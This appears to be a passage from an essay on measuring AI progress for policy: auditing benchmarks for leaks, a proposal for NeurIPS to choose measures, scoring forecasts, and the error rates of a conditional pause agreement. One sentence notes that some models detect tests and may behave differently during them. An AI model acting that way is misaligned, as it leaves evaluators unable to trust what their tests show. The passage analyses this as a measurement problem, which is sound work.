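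Benchmarks need auditing too, because a faulty one can mislead everybody who agreed to use it. If 10% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model scores about 90%, and people may mistake the test's limit for a slowdown in AI. Leaked questions inflate scores and can make progress look faster than it is. An auditor can check for leaks by writing new questions of equal difficulty and comparing the results. A model that scores 80% on the old set and 60% on the new one has probably seen some of the old answers. METR did something similar when it removed or revised 68 of its tasks, but it was auditing its own work. A newer problem is that some models can detect tests and may behave differently during them.

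Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, the largest conference of AI researchers, which drew over 16,000 people in 2024, choose the measures. The proposal starts with low-cost pilots: a working group that meets all year, a track for papers on policy, and public debates, with surveys of researchers before and after to see whether the debates changed anyone's mind. The two suggested topics are how to set thresholds, such as those based on training compute, and which tests to trust. The EU's AI Act already requires some developers to run "state of the art" evaluations, though scientists haven't agreed which ones qualify.

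Researchers might object that policy is not NeurIPS's business, or that they disagree too much to make a common assessment. Bommasani replies that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely at first, and that people who differ about the future can still agree on how to measure the present. Researchers could probably agree on tests, but they are less likely to agree on forecasts. A bigger problem is independence, since the AI industry funds much of the conference and employs many of its attendees. NeurIPS also has no access to unreleased models, so it could choose a measure but not apply it to the models where measurement matters most.

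Scoring public forecasts would add a record of who tends to be right. Under the Brier score, a common scoring rule, a forecaster who gives an event probability f gets a penalty of (1 − f)² if it happens and f² if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is 30% expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 30%, and 0.25 for reporting either 10% or 50%. Forecasters therefore do best by reporting what they believe, as long as they care only about the score. A company employee whose forecast could trigger a pause might accept a worse score to influence that decision.

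It also takes many questions to tell forecasters apart by their scores. Suppose each event in a series has a 60% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 60% while another always says 40%. It takes about 100 independent questions before the first forecaster's lead is reliably larger than luck would produce. Questions about AI are rarely independent, because one surprising model can settle ten of them at once. A useful forecasting institution would therefore ask many short-term questions about measures the parties had already fixed, such as each company's loss in six months. The *International AI Safety Report* already draws on the Forecasting Research Institute's work, so panels could naturally use the results there.

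### When a measure triggers a response

Open Philanthropy notes that conditional agreements between companies, like conditional laws, depend on accurate tests.

Suppose several companies agree to pause training for 90 days if AI progress reaches twice its old speed. Evaluators estimate the speed each quarter, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4. This is realistic, since METR's estimate from Anthropic's index had an error of roughly 0.33, before allowing for other ways of analyzing the scores. Suppose also that the true speed is either 1.6 times the old speed, which is tolerable, or 2.4 times, which is dangerous.

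| Estimate that triggers a pause | False alarms, if the true speed is 1.6 | Misses, if the true speed is 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 31% | 7% |
| 2.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 2.2 | 7% | 31% |

If the companies raised the threshold, they would get fewer false alarms but miss more periods of dangerous speed, and lowering it would have the opposite effect. The 16% chance of a false alarm also adds up, because the companies measure every quarter. With a threshold of 2.0 and a true speed of 1.6 all year, they would have a 50% chance of at least one needless pause. If the speed is dangerous in one quarter out of ten, only 37% of the alarms would be real. After two false alarms, some companies would probably leave the agreement.

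Averaging the estimates of four independent teams halves the error and cuts both false alarms and misses to about 2%. But if all four teams use the same flawed benchmarks, averaging doesn't remove the error they share.

The agreement could also require a less disruptive step before a pause. An estimate above 1.8 might trigger only a second, independent test, and the pause would start if that test gave more than 2.0. This lowers false alarms from 16% to 5% but raises misses from 16% to 21%. Companies that fear needless pauses might accept this version even if they would reject the simpler one.

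If a company games its estimate down by 0.3 through its choice of tests, the chance of missing a dangerous speed rises from 16% to 40% with a threshold of 2.0. Honest companies would then pause more often than dishonest ones, which would give them a reason to cheat too. Evaluators could make cheating harder by choosing some of the tests at random after training.

Anthropic's own policy has a threshold much like this one, and events in November showed how much depends on its wording. On November 9, the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The next day, in a document for prospective investors, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because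 one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. But if rivals had agreed to pause when Anthropic reached the threshold, whether each one paused could have depended on which document it read.
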